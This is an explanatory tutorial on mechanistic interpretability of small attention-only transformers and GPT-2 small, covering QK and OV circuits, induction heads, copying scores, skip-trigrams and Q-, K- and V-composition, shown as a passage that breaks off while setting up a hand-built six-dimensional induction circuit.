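# Teaching Q-, K- and V-composition with two-layer attention-only transformers, and what carries over to GPT-2 small

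## Attention heads, repeated text and the models used in class

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. It aims to describe the computation in steps that a person can follow and check. Beginners studying language models often start with the attention head, the component of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. They work with a very small transformer, which has two layers of attention heads and little else, and learn from its weights how a head in the lower layer and a head in the upper layer together continue text that has appeared before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did the original analysis at the AI company Anthropic, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied only models with two layers or fewer because large models were too complex to begin with, and left larger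 models for later work.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a common next step. Its attention heads follow essentially the same equations, but it has twelve layers, and its MLP layers and LayerNorm make its weights harder to interpret.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Usually, common words are single tokens and rarer ones are split. For example, "tokenized" becomes "token" and "ized" in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide to TransformerLens, a software library that Neel Nanda wrote for interpretability research.

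The embedding matrix gives each token a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one. The logits at position 7 therefore predict the token at position 8.

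Between embedding and unembedding, the model keeps a vector at each position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a head can read what another head wrote many layers earlier. But two heads need not interact at all. Each head in GPT-2 small computes a vector of 64 numbers and maps it into the stream's 768, which leaves room for heads to use separate directions.

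A transformer with no layers just multiplies its embedding and unembedding matrices, so its prediction depends only on the current token. The best it can learn is which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A transformer needs attention to use earlier tokens in its predictions.

### What one attention head computes

A head reads from a source position and writes to a destination position. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the residual stream vectors, one row per position. The head multiplies $X$ by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values:

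$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V$$

The dot product of a destination's query and a source's key is the attention score for that pair. Softmax turns the scores for each destination into weights that add up to one:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query or key, and $M$ is the causal mask. The mask is zero for the destination itself and for earlier positions, and minus infinity for later ones, so a head never reads text that comes after the destination. The grid $A$ is the attention pattern: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of attention that destination $i$ pays to source $j$. The head then averages the values using these shares, and an output matrix maps the average back to the full width of the stream:

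$$H = (AV)W_O$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only where the head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what it copies from there. Researchers accordingly study the two pairs separately, as the head's QK circuit and its OV circuit. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns and put the matrices on the left, so the same products appear in their paper in reverse order.)

A layer contains several heads. Textbooks usually describe stacking the heads' results into one vector and multiplying it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the output matrix and adding up the products, so a student can analyse one head at a time. All the heads in a layer run in parallel on the stream as it stood before the layer, so no head can use the output of another head in the same layer.

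MLP layers work on each position separately. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their paper because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they described the omission as a major weakness. LayerNorm acts each time a layer reads from the stream. It shifts the vector to have mean zero, divides it by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. The division makes the weights harder to interpret because it depends on the whole vector, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it. The standard GPT-2 small includes LayerNorm, though it may not contribute much to the predictions. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove it from every GPT-2 model with only a small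 rise in loss, 0.03 for the largest.

### Continuing repeated text

Students set out to explain how the model predicts repeated text. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the model should predict B. For example, many surnames can follow "Michael", but once "Michael Jordan" has appeared in an article, "Jordan" is a good guess the next time "Michael" appears.

Ordinary text is a poor test for this, because a model may know from training that "Jordan" often follows "Michael". A head could also get the answer right by a cruder method. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) mentions a head that attends to any earlier token that would plausibly come next and copies it, whether or not that token followed A before. Random tokens remove both possibilities, because nothing learned in training makes one random token likely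 to follow another, and only the earlier copy helps predict the next token. Nanda's notebook generates sequences of 50 random tokens, repeats each one, and plots GPT-2 small's loss at every position. Predictions go from very bad to very good at the halfway point.

Much smaller models do this too, but less confidently. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* gave TransformerLens's two-layer attention-only model random sequences of the form A B C D A. Across 1,000 sequences, the model assigned an average probability of 0.064 to B, which had followed the first A, and 0.001 to D, which had followed C. The probability for B is low but far above chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

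Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if it finds an earlier copy of the current token, attends to the token after it and raises that token's probability. A single layer of attention cannot produce one. In the sequence A B … A, the head at the second A needs to attend to B. But in a one-layer model, the residual stream at B holds only B's embedding and perhaps information about its position, with no record that A came before it. A head could match the second A to the first, but it would then copy A.

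In a two-layer model, a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and copies information about that token forward, so the residual stream at B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, an induction head in the second layer compares it with these records, attends to B and raises B's logit. The two steps must happen in different layers because heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output. Olsson and colleagues confirm that induction heads do not occur in one-layer models.

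To find such heads, courses use the induction score, the average attention that a head pays to the correct earlier position on a repeated random sequence. Take A B C A B C, with positions 0 to 5. The second A is at position 3 and the B it should read is at position 1, two places back. For a block of $N$ tokens the distance is always $N-1$, so the score averages one diagonal line of the attention pattern over the second copy:

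$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N}^{2N-1} A_{i,\,i-(N-1)}$$

A score near 1 means the head puts nearly all its attention on the right positions. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, counting both from zero) scores very high on blocks of 50 tokens, where the correct source is 49 places back. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, a companion to the ARENA course in AI safety engineering, the ARENA notebook's version of the score also includes two destinations from the first copy. This lowers scores by a few per cent but doesn't change the ranking of heads.

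A head that always attended exactly 49 places back, whatever the tokens, would get a perfect score on blocks of 50. Repeating the test with other block lengths and with a shuffled second half would help identify such a head. The score also measures only attention, not whether the head's output raises the probability of the correct token, which the definition requires, or whether the model depends on the head. The choice of text matters too. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified the 192 heads of a model with a newer attention design using previous-token and induction scores, but measured them on 50 passages of simple stories. It found five induction heads, all in one layer. Some of that attention could have other causes, which random tokens would help rule out.

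### The three models

Courses and tutorials on this circuit mostly use three models. The first two have very similar names, so students can easily confuse their results.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width of stream | MLPs | LayerNorm | Treatment of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `attn_only_2L_half` (ARENA course) | 2 | 12 | 768 | No | No | Position vectors enter queries and keys only |
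| `attn-only-2l` (TransformerLens) | 2 | 8 | 512 | No | Yes | Position vectors added to the residual stream |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 768 | Yes, 3,072 neurons each | Yes | Position vectors added to the residual stream |

The last column shows how each model represents position, which is necessary because attention by itself has no information about word order. GPT-2 small learns one vector for each of its 1,024 possible positions and adds it to the token's embedding, so every later component can read it. The ARENA checkpoint uses Shortformer, which includes position vectors when computing a head's queries and keys but not its values. The residual stream then carries no position information directly, which makes the circuit easier to analyse and, according to arena-in-12-weeks, lets induction heads form two to three times earlier in training.

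Nanda trained `attn-only-2l` as one of twelve toy models with one to four layers. According to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, their training data was 22 billion tokens, 80 per cent web text and 20 per cent Python code, and Nanda hoped that their circuits would also appear in far larger models.

Head numbers do not carry over between models because they are an accident of training. In the ARENA checkpoint, the strongest induction heads are usually 1.4 and 1.10, and 0.7 is a prominent previous-token head. In TransformerLens's model, the corresponding heads are 1.6 and 0.3. Researchers also use two-layer models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied one with 3 million parameters, in which the induction heads are 1.6 and 1.7 and the previous-token heads are 0.1 and 0.4. In all three models, the previous-token heads are in layer 0 and the induction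 heads are in layer 1.

The course notebooks load these models through a class named HookedTransformer, which TransformerLens' *Model Tables* lists as deprecated since version 3.0. Readers who run the code today will see a warning, but existing code still works throughout the 3.x versions.

### Weights and activations

Any of these models can be studied through its activations or its weights. Activations are the quantities a model computes afresh for each input, such as residual stream vectors, attention patterns and logits. Weights are the matrices learned in training, which stay the same for every input. The induction score is computed from activations, so it supports claims only about the inputs tested. For example, head 1.4 of the ARENA checkpoint looks like an induction head on repeated random tokens, but on ordinary prose it can look like a head that attends to the first token.

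Analyzing a model's weights can support claims that hold for all inputs. In a model without LayerNorm or MLPs, the attention score between any two residual stream vectors depends only on those vectors and the head's query and key matrices, so multiplying these matrices shows what the head responds to without choosing a prompt. Similarly, multiplying the matrix through which one head writes by the matrix through which a head in a later layer reads shows how much the two can communicate. The scoring rule is the same for every input, although the actual attention also depends on which other tokens are present, because softmax normalizes the scores across them.

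There is some evidence that heads remain readable in this way when MLPs are present. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle-layer weights of three small character-level transformers with MLPs and asked which heads copy. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu's measurements had identified. Claude did badly when asked to identify the training language from the same weights. It answered English every time, although only one of the three models had trained on English. Finding a copying head is also much easier than establishing which earlier head it depends on.

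Researchers studying larger models have so far tended to analyse activations rather than weights. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour because analysing weights becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs. The interpretability research company Goodfire (May 2026) judged that the field knew a lot about representations but had still made little progress in understanding how parameters perform computations on them. A student who finishes the exercise on the ARENA checkpoint has an explanation based on the weights of a model without LayerNorm, MLPs or position vectors in its residual stream. GPT-2 small has all three, and 144 heads where the checkpoint has 24, so the explanation may not hold there.

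## QK and OV circuits: reading one head from its weights

A head has four weight matrices, but its behavior depends only on two products of them, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. Many different sets of four matrices give exactly the same head, so a beginner who looks at the matrices one at a time learns very little. The two products follow in a few lines from the formulas for queries, keys and values.

### From four matrices to two

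Let the row vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the residual stream at destination $i$ and source $j$. Before scaling, the attention score is then:

$$q_i k_j^T = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^T = x_i \, W_Q W_K^T \, x_j^T = x_i \, W_{QK} \, x_j^T$$

The score is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. If $x_j$ is the sum of an embedding and an earlier head's output, the score is the sum of the scores for those two parts. The form is usually not symmetric, so token A may attend strongly to token B, while B attends only weakly to A when their positions are swapped.

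The head's output at the destination simplifies in the same way:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, x_j W_V W_O = \sum_j A_{ij} \, x_j W_{OV}$$

The destination vector affects the head's output only through the attention $A_{ij}$. The head applies the same linear map $W_{OV}$ to every source vector and sums the results, weighted by $A_{ij}$. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that the model runs twice, first to record all its attention patterns and then again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model without LayerNorm, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

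To see that only the products matter, take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $R$. Replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q R$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (R^{-1})^T$. Every query and key changes, but the product does not:

$$(W_Q R)\left(W_K (R^{-1})^T\right)^T = W_Q R R^{-1} W_K^T = W_{QK}$$

Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $W_V R$ and $W_O$ with $R^{-1} W_O$ leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged. In the simplest case, doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged. So neither the size of $W_Q$ on its own nor any single entry of a key vector has meaning. Doubling $W_{QK}$ does change the head, because it doubles the gaps between scores and concentrates the attention on fewer sources.

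### Shape and rank

In GPT-2 small, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are each 768 by 64, and $W_O$ is 64 by 768. $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are therefore 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output. When a head copies from a source, it reads at most 64 directions of the stream there, ignores the rest, and writes to at most 64 directions at the destination. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) stress in *Formulation*, a set of university course notes, that the weights alone fix these directions.

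A tiny head makes this concrete. Give the stream four numbers and the head two:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a source vector $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ by $W_V W_O$ gives $(0, 0, x_1, x_2)$. The head copies the first two numbers at the source into the last two places at the destination. Exercises on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Elhage and colleagues published their paper, have students write such matrices by hand and multiply them. The solutions describe the product as the head's full operation when it moves information between positions.

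The QK and OV products are only for analysis. Each has 589,824 entries, while the two matrices multiplied to form it have 98,304 in total, so generating text with the products would waste a lot of computation.

### Full circuits: from tokens to tokens

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ act on residual stream vectors, and the individual numbers in those vectors have no fixed meaning either. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Tokens do have a fixed meaning. Multiplying by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives full circuits, which relate tokens to tokens:

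$$\text{full QK} = W_E W_{QK} W_E^T, \qquad \text{full OV} = W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

In the column notation of Elhage and colleagues, the full QK circuit is $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ and the full OV circuit is $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. With GPT-2's vocabulary, both matrices are 50,257 by 50,257. The entry in row B and column A of the full QK circuit is the attention score when B is the destination token and A is the source token. The entry in row C and column A of the full OV circuit is how much the head adds to C's logit when it attends only to A.

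For a one-layer attention-only model, these matrices come straight out of the equation for the logits. Let $T$ be the matrix that marks which token is at each position, so that the stream starts as $T W_E$. Each head $h$ adds its output, and the unembedding then acts on the sum:

$$\text{logits} = T \, W_E W_U + \sum_h A^h \, T \left(W_E W_{OV}^h W_U\right)$$

The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, the only term in a model with no layers. Every other term is one head's attention pattern applied to its full OV circuit.

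Scores in different rows of the full QK circuit can't be compared directly. Softmax normalizes over the sources available to one destination, so adding 10 to every score in a row doesn't change the attention. A score of 8 in the row for "in" may mean less attention than a score of 3 in the row for "at". Elhage and colleagues say there is no clearly right way to put different rows on the same scale.

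The full QK circuit also leaves out position. If the model adds position vectors $p_i$ and $p_j$ before computing queries and keys, the score becomes $(x_i + p_i) W_{QK} (x_j + p_j)^T$. This expands into four terms, and the full QK circuit covers only $x_i W_{QK} x_j^T$. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tended to have a few heads that depend mainly on position, such as one that attends to the current or previous token. A table of token-pair scores explains very little about where these heads attend.

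In later layers, the stream also contains the outputs of earlier components, so the full circuits describe only what a head does with the embedding itself. (For GPT-2 small, researchers often replace the raw embedding with an effective embedding that includes the first MLP.)

### Working with a matrix too large to form

A full circuit in GPT-2 small has about 2.5 billion entries. At four bytes each, that is 10 gigabytes for one circuit of one head, and about 1.5 terabytes for the OV circuits of all 144 heads. But the rank is still at most 64, because everything passes through the head's 64 dimensions. The full OV circuit can be split there:

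$$M = AB, \qquad A = W_E W_V, \qquad B = W_O W_U$$

The matrix $A$ is 50,257 by 64 and $B$ is 64 by 50,257. Together they hold 6.4 million numbers and take up about 26 megabytes. Multiplying one row of $A$ by $B$ gives the row of $M$ for that token, so a student can look up any token without computing the other rows. To find the largest entry in every row, they can compute the rows in batches and discard each batch once they have recorded its largest entries.

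TransformerLens does this with a class called FactoredMatrix, which stores $A$ and $B$ separately. When a user multiplies a factored matrix by another large matrix, the class changes just one of the factors. Eigenvalues need a further trick, since computing them for a 50,257 by 50,257 matrix would be hopeless. The source code, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), uses the 64 by 64 matrix $BA$ instead and includes a short proof that this works. If $BAv = kv$, then

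$$AB(Av) = A(BAv) = k(Av)$$

so $Av$ is an eigenvector of $AB$ with the same eigenvalue $k$. The large matrix has no other eigenvalues except zeros. With this method, a demo notebook from TransformerLens gets the eigenvalues of the full OV circuit for every head in GPT-2 small in a few seconds.

The small matrix also avoids a numerical problem. The notebook builds a 5 by 5 matrix of rank 2, whose nonzero eigenvalues are about −6.29 and 2.31. The standard routine also returns three tiny eigenvalues that should be exactly zero. Rounding error makes some of them positive and others negative, so a student who counted positive eigenvalues this way would include some that should be zero. $AB$ and $BA$ generally have different singular values, though, so the class computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) from the singular values of $AB$.

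### Testing whether a head copies

An induction head has to raise the probability of the token it attends to. In the full OV circuit, this copying shows up on the diagonal, where the source and output tokens are the same. The most direct test is to count how often the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Elhage and colleagues also mention a looser test, which checks whether each source token is among the $k$ tokens it raises most. A head can then still pass if it gives a larger boost to the same word with a capital letter or a leading space.

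The other test uses eigenvalues. A row vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ if $vM = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted mixture of tokens, and a positive $\lambda$ means that the mixture raises its own logits. The weights usually have both signs. For example, singular words might have positive weights and plural words negative ones, so that each group raises its own members and lowers the other's. A negative $\lambda$ means that the mixture lowers its own logits. Complex eigenvalues mean that the head turns some mixtures into different ones. TransformerLens summarises all of them in one copying score:

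$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is a positive real number, and it should be near 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Elhage and colleagues judged from the eigenvalues that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and they reached the same conclusion by reading the individual weights. They also saw some heads that have large negative eigenvalues and attend mostly to the current token. These heads may be deleting information from the residual stream.

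The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and a head's full OV circuit is as follows:

| Source token | Effect on logit of a | Effect on logit of b | Effect on logit of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| b | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| c | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Token a raises the logit of b most, token b that of c, and token c that of a. Token b even lowers its own logit. No token raises its own logit most, so the head fails the diagonal test on all three rows. However, the eigenvalues are 1, 2 and 3, so its copying score is 1, the maximum.

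This happens because two of the eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction. They are $(1, 3, 0)$, a mixture of one part a and three parts b, with eigenvalue 1, and $(1, 2, 0)$, with eigenvalue 2. The head copies both mixtures, but token b on its own is the first minus the second, so attending to b gives $1 \times (1,3,0) - 2 \times (1,2,0) = (-1,-1,0)$, the second row of the table. If the eigenvectors were at right angles to each other, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that no token lowered its own logit.

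It is also possible to pass the diagonal test and get a poor copying score:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a head's OV circuit for three tokens is a matrix with 0 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Each token's largest entry is its own, but the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and −2, so the copying score is 0. Adding 1 to every entry gives the identity matrix, which scores 1. The two heads make identical predictions, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output. The low score is therefore misleading. Subtracting each row's mean before computing the eigenvalues changes them to 1, 1 and 0, which raises the score to 1.

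Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits, and they described such a matrix as copying "on average". The eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum, so a positive score means that tokens raise their own logits on average, but it does not compare the diagonal with the rest of each row. They were also unsure what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. They kept the eigenvalue summary because positive eigenvalues are unlikely to arise by chance and matched what they found by hand, and they later applied it to induction heads.

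The copying score also depends on which matrix is used. A TransformerLens notebook computed it for each head in GPT-2 small from both $W_{OV}$ and the full OV circuit. The scores were highly correlated, with some outliers that the notebook does not explain. $W_{OV}$ can mislead for a head like the four-number one above, which moves its information perfectly but to different places in the stream, so all its eigenvalues are zero and the score is undefined. A previous-token head could look similar if it stores its record away from the directions that hold the current token. No single number settles whether a head copies, so it is sensible to report both tests and look at some of the rows.

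### Skip-trigrams: what one layer can do

In a one-layer model, heads cannot read each other's output. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model as a combination of bigrams, from the direct path, and skip-trigrams, from the heads. In a skip-trigram, A … B C, the current token B attends to an earlier token A, and this raises the probability that C comes next. One entry of the full QK circuit gives the score for B attending to A, and one entry of the full OV circuit gives the effect of A on C.

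Most of the heads examined used much of their capacity for copying: they attended to an earlier token and made the same token, or a similar one, more likely to come next. For example, if "lambda" has appeared earlier, one head makes it more likely after the characters that open a LaTeX command. Some heads complete words that the tokenizer splits. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". At "R", the head attends to the earlier " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely. This looks a little like induction, but the head has only learned these particular tokens. Other skip-trigrams record facts. If "Israel" has appeared earlier, a head at "K" makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset".

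A skip-trigram is a fixed association that the model learned in training, so it cannot help with a pairing that appears for the first time in the current text. *Attention with Markov* studies transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. It reports that models with two or more layers consistently develop induction heads and estimate the transition probabilities from the current sequence. Single-layer models instead learn one fixed set of probabilities, and they often fail even at that and get stuck predicting each symbol by its overall frequency.

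One-layer models also make a characteristic mistake. The QK circuit links A to B and the OV circuit links A to C, but nothing in the head links B to C. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "in" pays 0.6 of its attention to "keep" and "at" pays 0.4, and that attending fully to "keep" adds 5 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay". The head then adds these amounts:

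| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| at | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The ratio between the columns is 5 to 3 in both rows, whatever the attention weights. A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". In this example it even favours "mind" over "bay" after "at". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights, though they did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions. Other parts of the model can reduce these errors. The direct path depends on the current token, so it can raise "bay" after "at", and a second head could handle one of the two phrases.

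### Are one-layer models just skip-trigrams?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that their method puts a one-layer model into a form where every parameter is understandable. Other researchers objected that such a model can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. A head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others, so a token's effect depends on what else is in the text.

Their counterexample has only four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter after Q. Seeing A, B, C or D alone doesn't help, because each appears once with T and once with F. With skip-trigrams, each earlier letter would add a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F. The amounts for A and C would need a positive sum, and so would those for B and D, which makes the total for all four letters positive. But A and D would need a negative sum, as would B and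 C, which makes the same total negative. So no set of amounts works. (A constant preference for T or F after Q would not help, since it adds equally to both totals.)

Two heads in one layer can solve the task. If B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to it and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and raises the logit of T for C and of F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, but raises F for C and T for D. The row for B in the first head's full OV circuit is all zeros, so a student looking for skip-trigrams would overlook B, although its presence determines whether the head writes anything. A real model might use this trick to stop a head that suggests related nouns in news articles from acting on computer code, by having the head attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing.

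One of the paper's authors replied that the example was a helpful clarification and described the effect as competition between skip-trigrams. On this view, an entry in the QK circuit measures how strongly a token attracts attention, and a higher-scoring token can block a lower-scoring one. The author had known about this competition but had not realised it could produce this behaviour. The paper mentions in a footnote that attention depends on all the available source tokens.

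Skip-trigrams are only an approximation, though informal tests on trained models suggested that they are a moderately good one. The QK and OV circuits are still exact, because the equations already include the softmax, where source tokens compete for attention. A single pair of QK and OV entries is not a complete rule, since a large QK score leads to high attention only if no other source token in the text has a larger one. A student should therefore compare the score with those of likely competitors, including tokens whose OV rows are close to zero.

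## Q-, K- and V-composition told apart

By layer 1, the residual stream holds the outputs of the layer-0 heads as well as the embeddings. A layer-1 head can read an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Two heads can compose in more than one of these ways at once. Replacing the stream with the sum of its parts and multiplying out shows how the three differ.

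### Expanding the attention score

Take a layer-0 head $a$ and a layer-1 head $b$ in a model without LayerNorm. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $r_i$ the vector that head $a$ writes there:

$$r_i = \sum_k A^a_{ik} \, e_k W_{OV}^a$$

Head $b$ reads $e_i + r_i$ at the destination and $e_j + r_j$ at the source. Its attention score, before scaling, is therefore a sum of four terms:

$$(e_i + r_i) \, W_{QK}^b \, (e_j + r_j)^T = e_i W_{QK}^b e_j^T + r_i W_{QK}^b e_j^T + e_i W_{QK}^b r_j^T + r_i W_{QK}^b r_j^T$$

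| Term | Query built from | Key built from | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_i W_{QK}^b e_j^T$ | Embedding | Embedding | No composition |
| $r_i W_{QK}^b e_j^T$ | Output of head $a$ | Embedding | Q-composition |
| $e_i W_{QK}^b r_j^T$ | Embedding | Output of head $a$ | K-composition |
| $r_i W_{QK}^b r_j^T$ | Output of head $a$ | Output of head $a$ | Q- and K-composition together |

The term without composition is the full QK circuit of a one-layer model. Writing out $r_j$ in the K-composition term shows what the earlier head adds:

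$$e_i W_{QK}^b r_j^T = \sum_k A^a_{jk} \; e_i \, W_{QK}^b (W_{OV}^a)^T \, e_k^T$$

The score for attending to $j$ now depends on the token at $k$, the position that head $a$ attended to from $j$. If $a$ is a previous-token head, then $k$ is $j-1$, and the attention B receives depends on the token before B. Elhage and colleagues write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. $A_q$ describes how information moved between positions before reaching the query, $A_k$ does the same for the key, and $W$ compares the two. The simplest induction head needs one such term, in which $A_q$ is the identity (the current token has not moved), $A_k$ attends one position back, and $W$ gives a high score when the two tokens are the same.

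With 12 heads in layer 0, as in the ARENA checkpoint, each side of the score has 13 parts, so the expansion has 169 terms. One term has no composition, 12 have only Q-composition, 12 have only K-composition, and 144 have both, with a head's output on each side.

The expansion is exact for scores but not for attention, because softmax acts on the total. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) expands a whole two-layer model into ten terms, counting each layer's heads together. Three terms involve no composition, three involve one and four involve several. The paper warns that softmax keeps the expansion from being strictly true. Terms are therefore best compared by how much each adds to the score. A term that adds 5 to one source's score multiplies that source's attention relative to every other source by $e^5$, about 148, whatever the other terms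 are.

### Expanding the output

The same substitution in the output of head $b$ gives two terms:

$$\sum_j A^b_{ij} (e_j + r_j) W_{OV}^b = \sum_j A^b_{ij} \, e_j W_{OV}^b + \sum_k (A^b A^a)_{ik} \; e_k \, W_{OV}^a W_{OV}^b$$

The last term is V-composition. Head $a$ moves information from $k$ to $j$, and head $b$ moves it on from $j$ to $i$. Elhage and colleagues call the combination a virtual attention head, because it has the same form as an ordinary head. Its attention pattern is $A^b A^a$, whose rows still sum to one, and its OV matrix is $W_{OV}^a W_{OV}^b$.

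Two previous-token heads, for example, make a virtual head that attends two positions back. An exercise on Transformer Circuits Thread has students build one, using a residual stream of 16 numbers and heads that each carry four. The layer-0 head copies four numbers from the previous token. The layer-1 head copies three more from the previous token, plus one that the layer-0 head had copied there from the token before it. The two heads thus use seven of their eight dimensions for the previous token and one for the token two back, so the smaller task doesn't take up a whole head.

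Virtual heads quickly outnumber real ones. Two layers of 12 heads each have 144 virtual heads, and GPT-2 small has 9,504, counting only those made from two heads. Elhage and colleagues speculate that large models use virtual heads for tasks that need little information, such as checking whether a text is in the past tense.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that virtual heads made little difference in its two-layer model. The researchers measured this by running the model several times, with the attention patterns frozen after the first run. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added nothing to the residual stream, so only the direct path from embedding to unembedding affected the predictions. The third run added the saved outputs, which the heads had computed from embeddings alone, so it included the individual heads but no virtual ones. The difference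 between this run's loss and the full model's was the virtual heads' contribution. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, the experiment did not measure the effect of Q- or K-composition.

### Where a head attends and what it carries

The Q- and K-composition terms are inside the softmax, so they change $A^b$, the attention pattern of the later head $b$. V-composition doesn't change $A^b$, but it changes the vectors that the head averages. If a student subtracts the output of the earlier head $a$ from the input to $W_V^b$ only, head $b$ attends exactly as before but copies different information. Subtracting it from the input to $W_Q^b$ or $W_K^b$ instead changes where head $b$ attends, but not the vector available at each source position.

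In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) made these three subtractions in a trained two-layer model with one head per layer. The input is one of 60 possible sequences of three names, such as "John Mary John", and the model has to predict the name that appears only once. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points without Q-composition, 93 without V-composition and 27 without K-composition.

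These figures add up to far more than 100, so they can't be read as shares of a total. An accuracy near zero is worse than guessing between the two names, so the subtraction did more than remove useful information. It also gave the later head inputs unlike any it received in training. According to the paper's abstract, the model composes mainly through queries and keys, but in this test V-composition mattered much more than K-composition.

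### An induction circuit in six dimensions

An induction circuit is small enough to build by hand. Give the stream six dimensions, three for the current token and three for the previous one. The vocabulary is A, B and C, plus a marker for the beginning of the text, BOS, whose embedding is the zero vector. Let $I$ be the 3 by 3 identity matrix and $0$ a block of zeros. The embedding matrix, with rows for A, B and C, and the unembedding matrix both use only the current-token dimensions:

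$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_U = \begin{pmatrix} I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The text is BOS A B C A, with positions 0 to 4. Head $a$ is a previous-token head, so its attention should depend only on position. Give each position a vector of five numbers with a single 1 in it, and let only this head's queries and keys use these vectors. Set $W_Q^a$ to the matrix on the left below and $W_K^a$ to the identity, so that their product is also the matrix on the left. (The weights here already include the scaling by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.) After the causal mask and softmax, the attention pattern is, to many decimal places, the matrix on the right:

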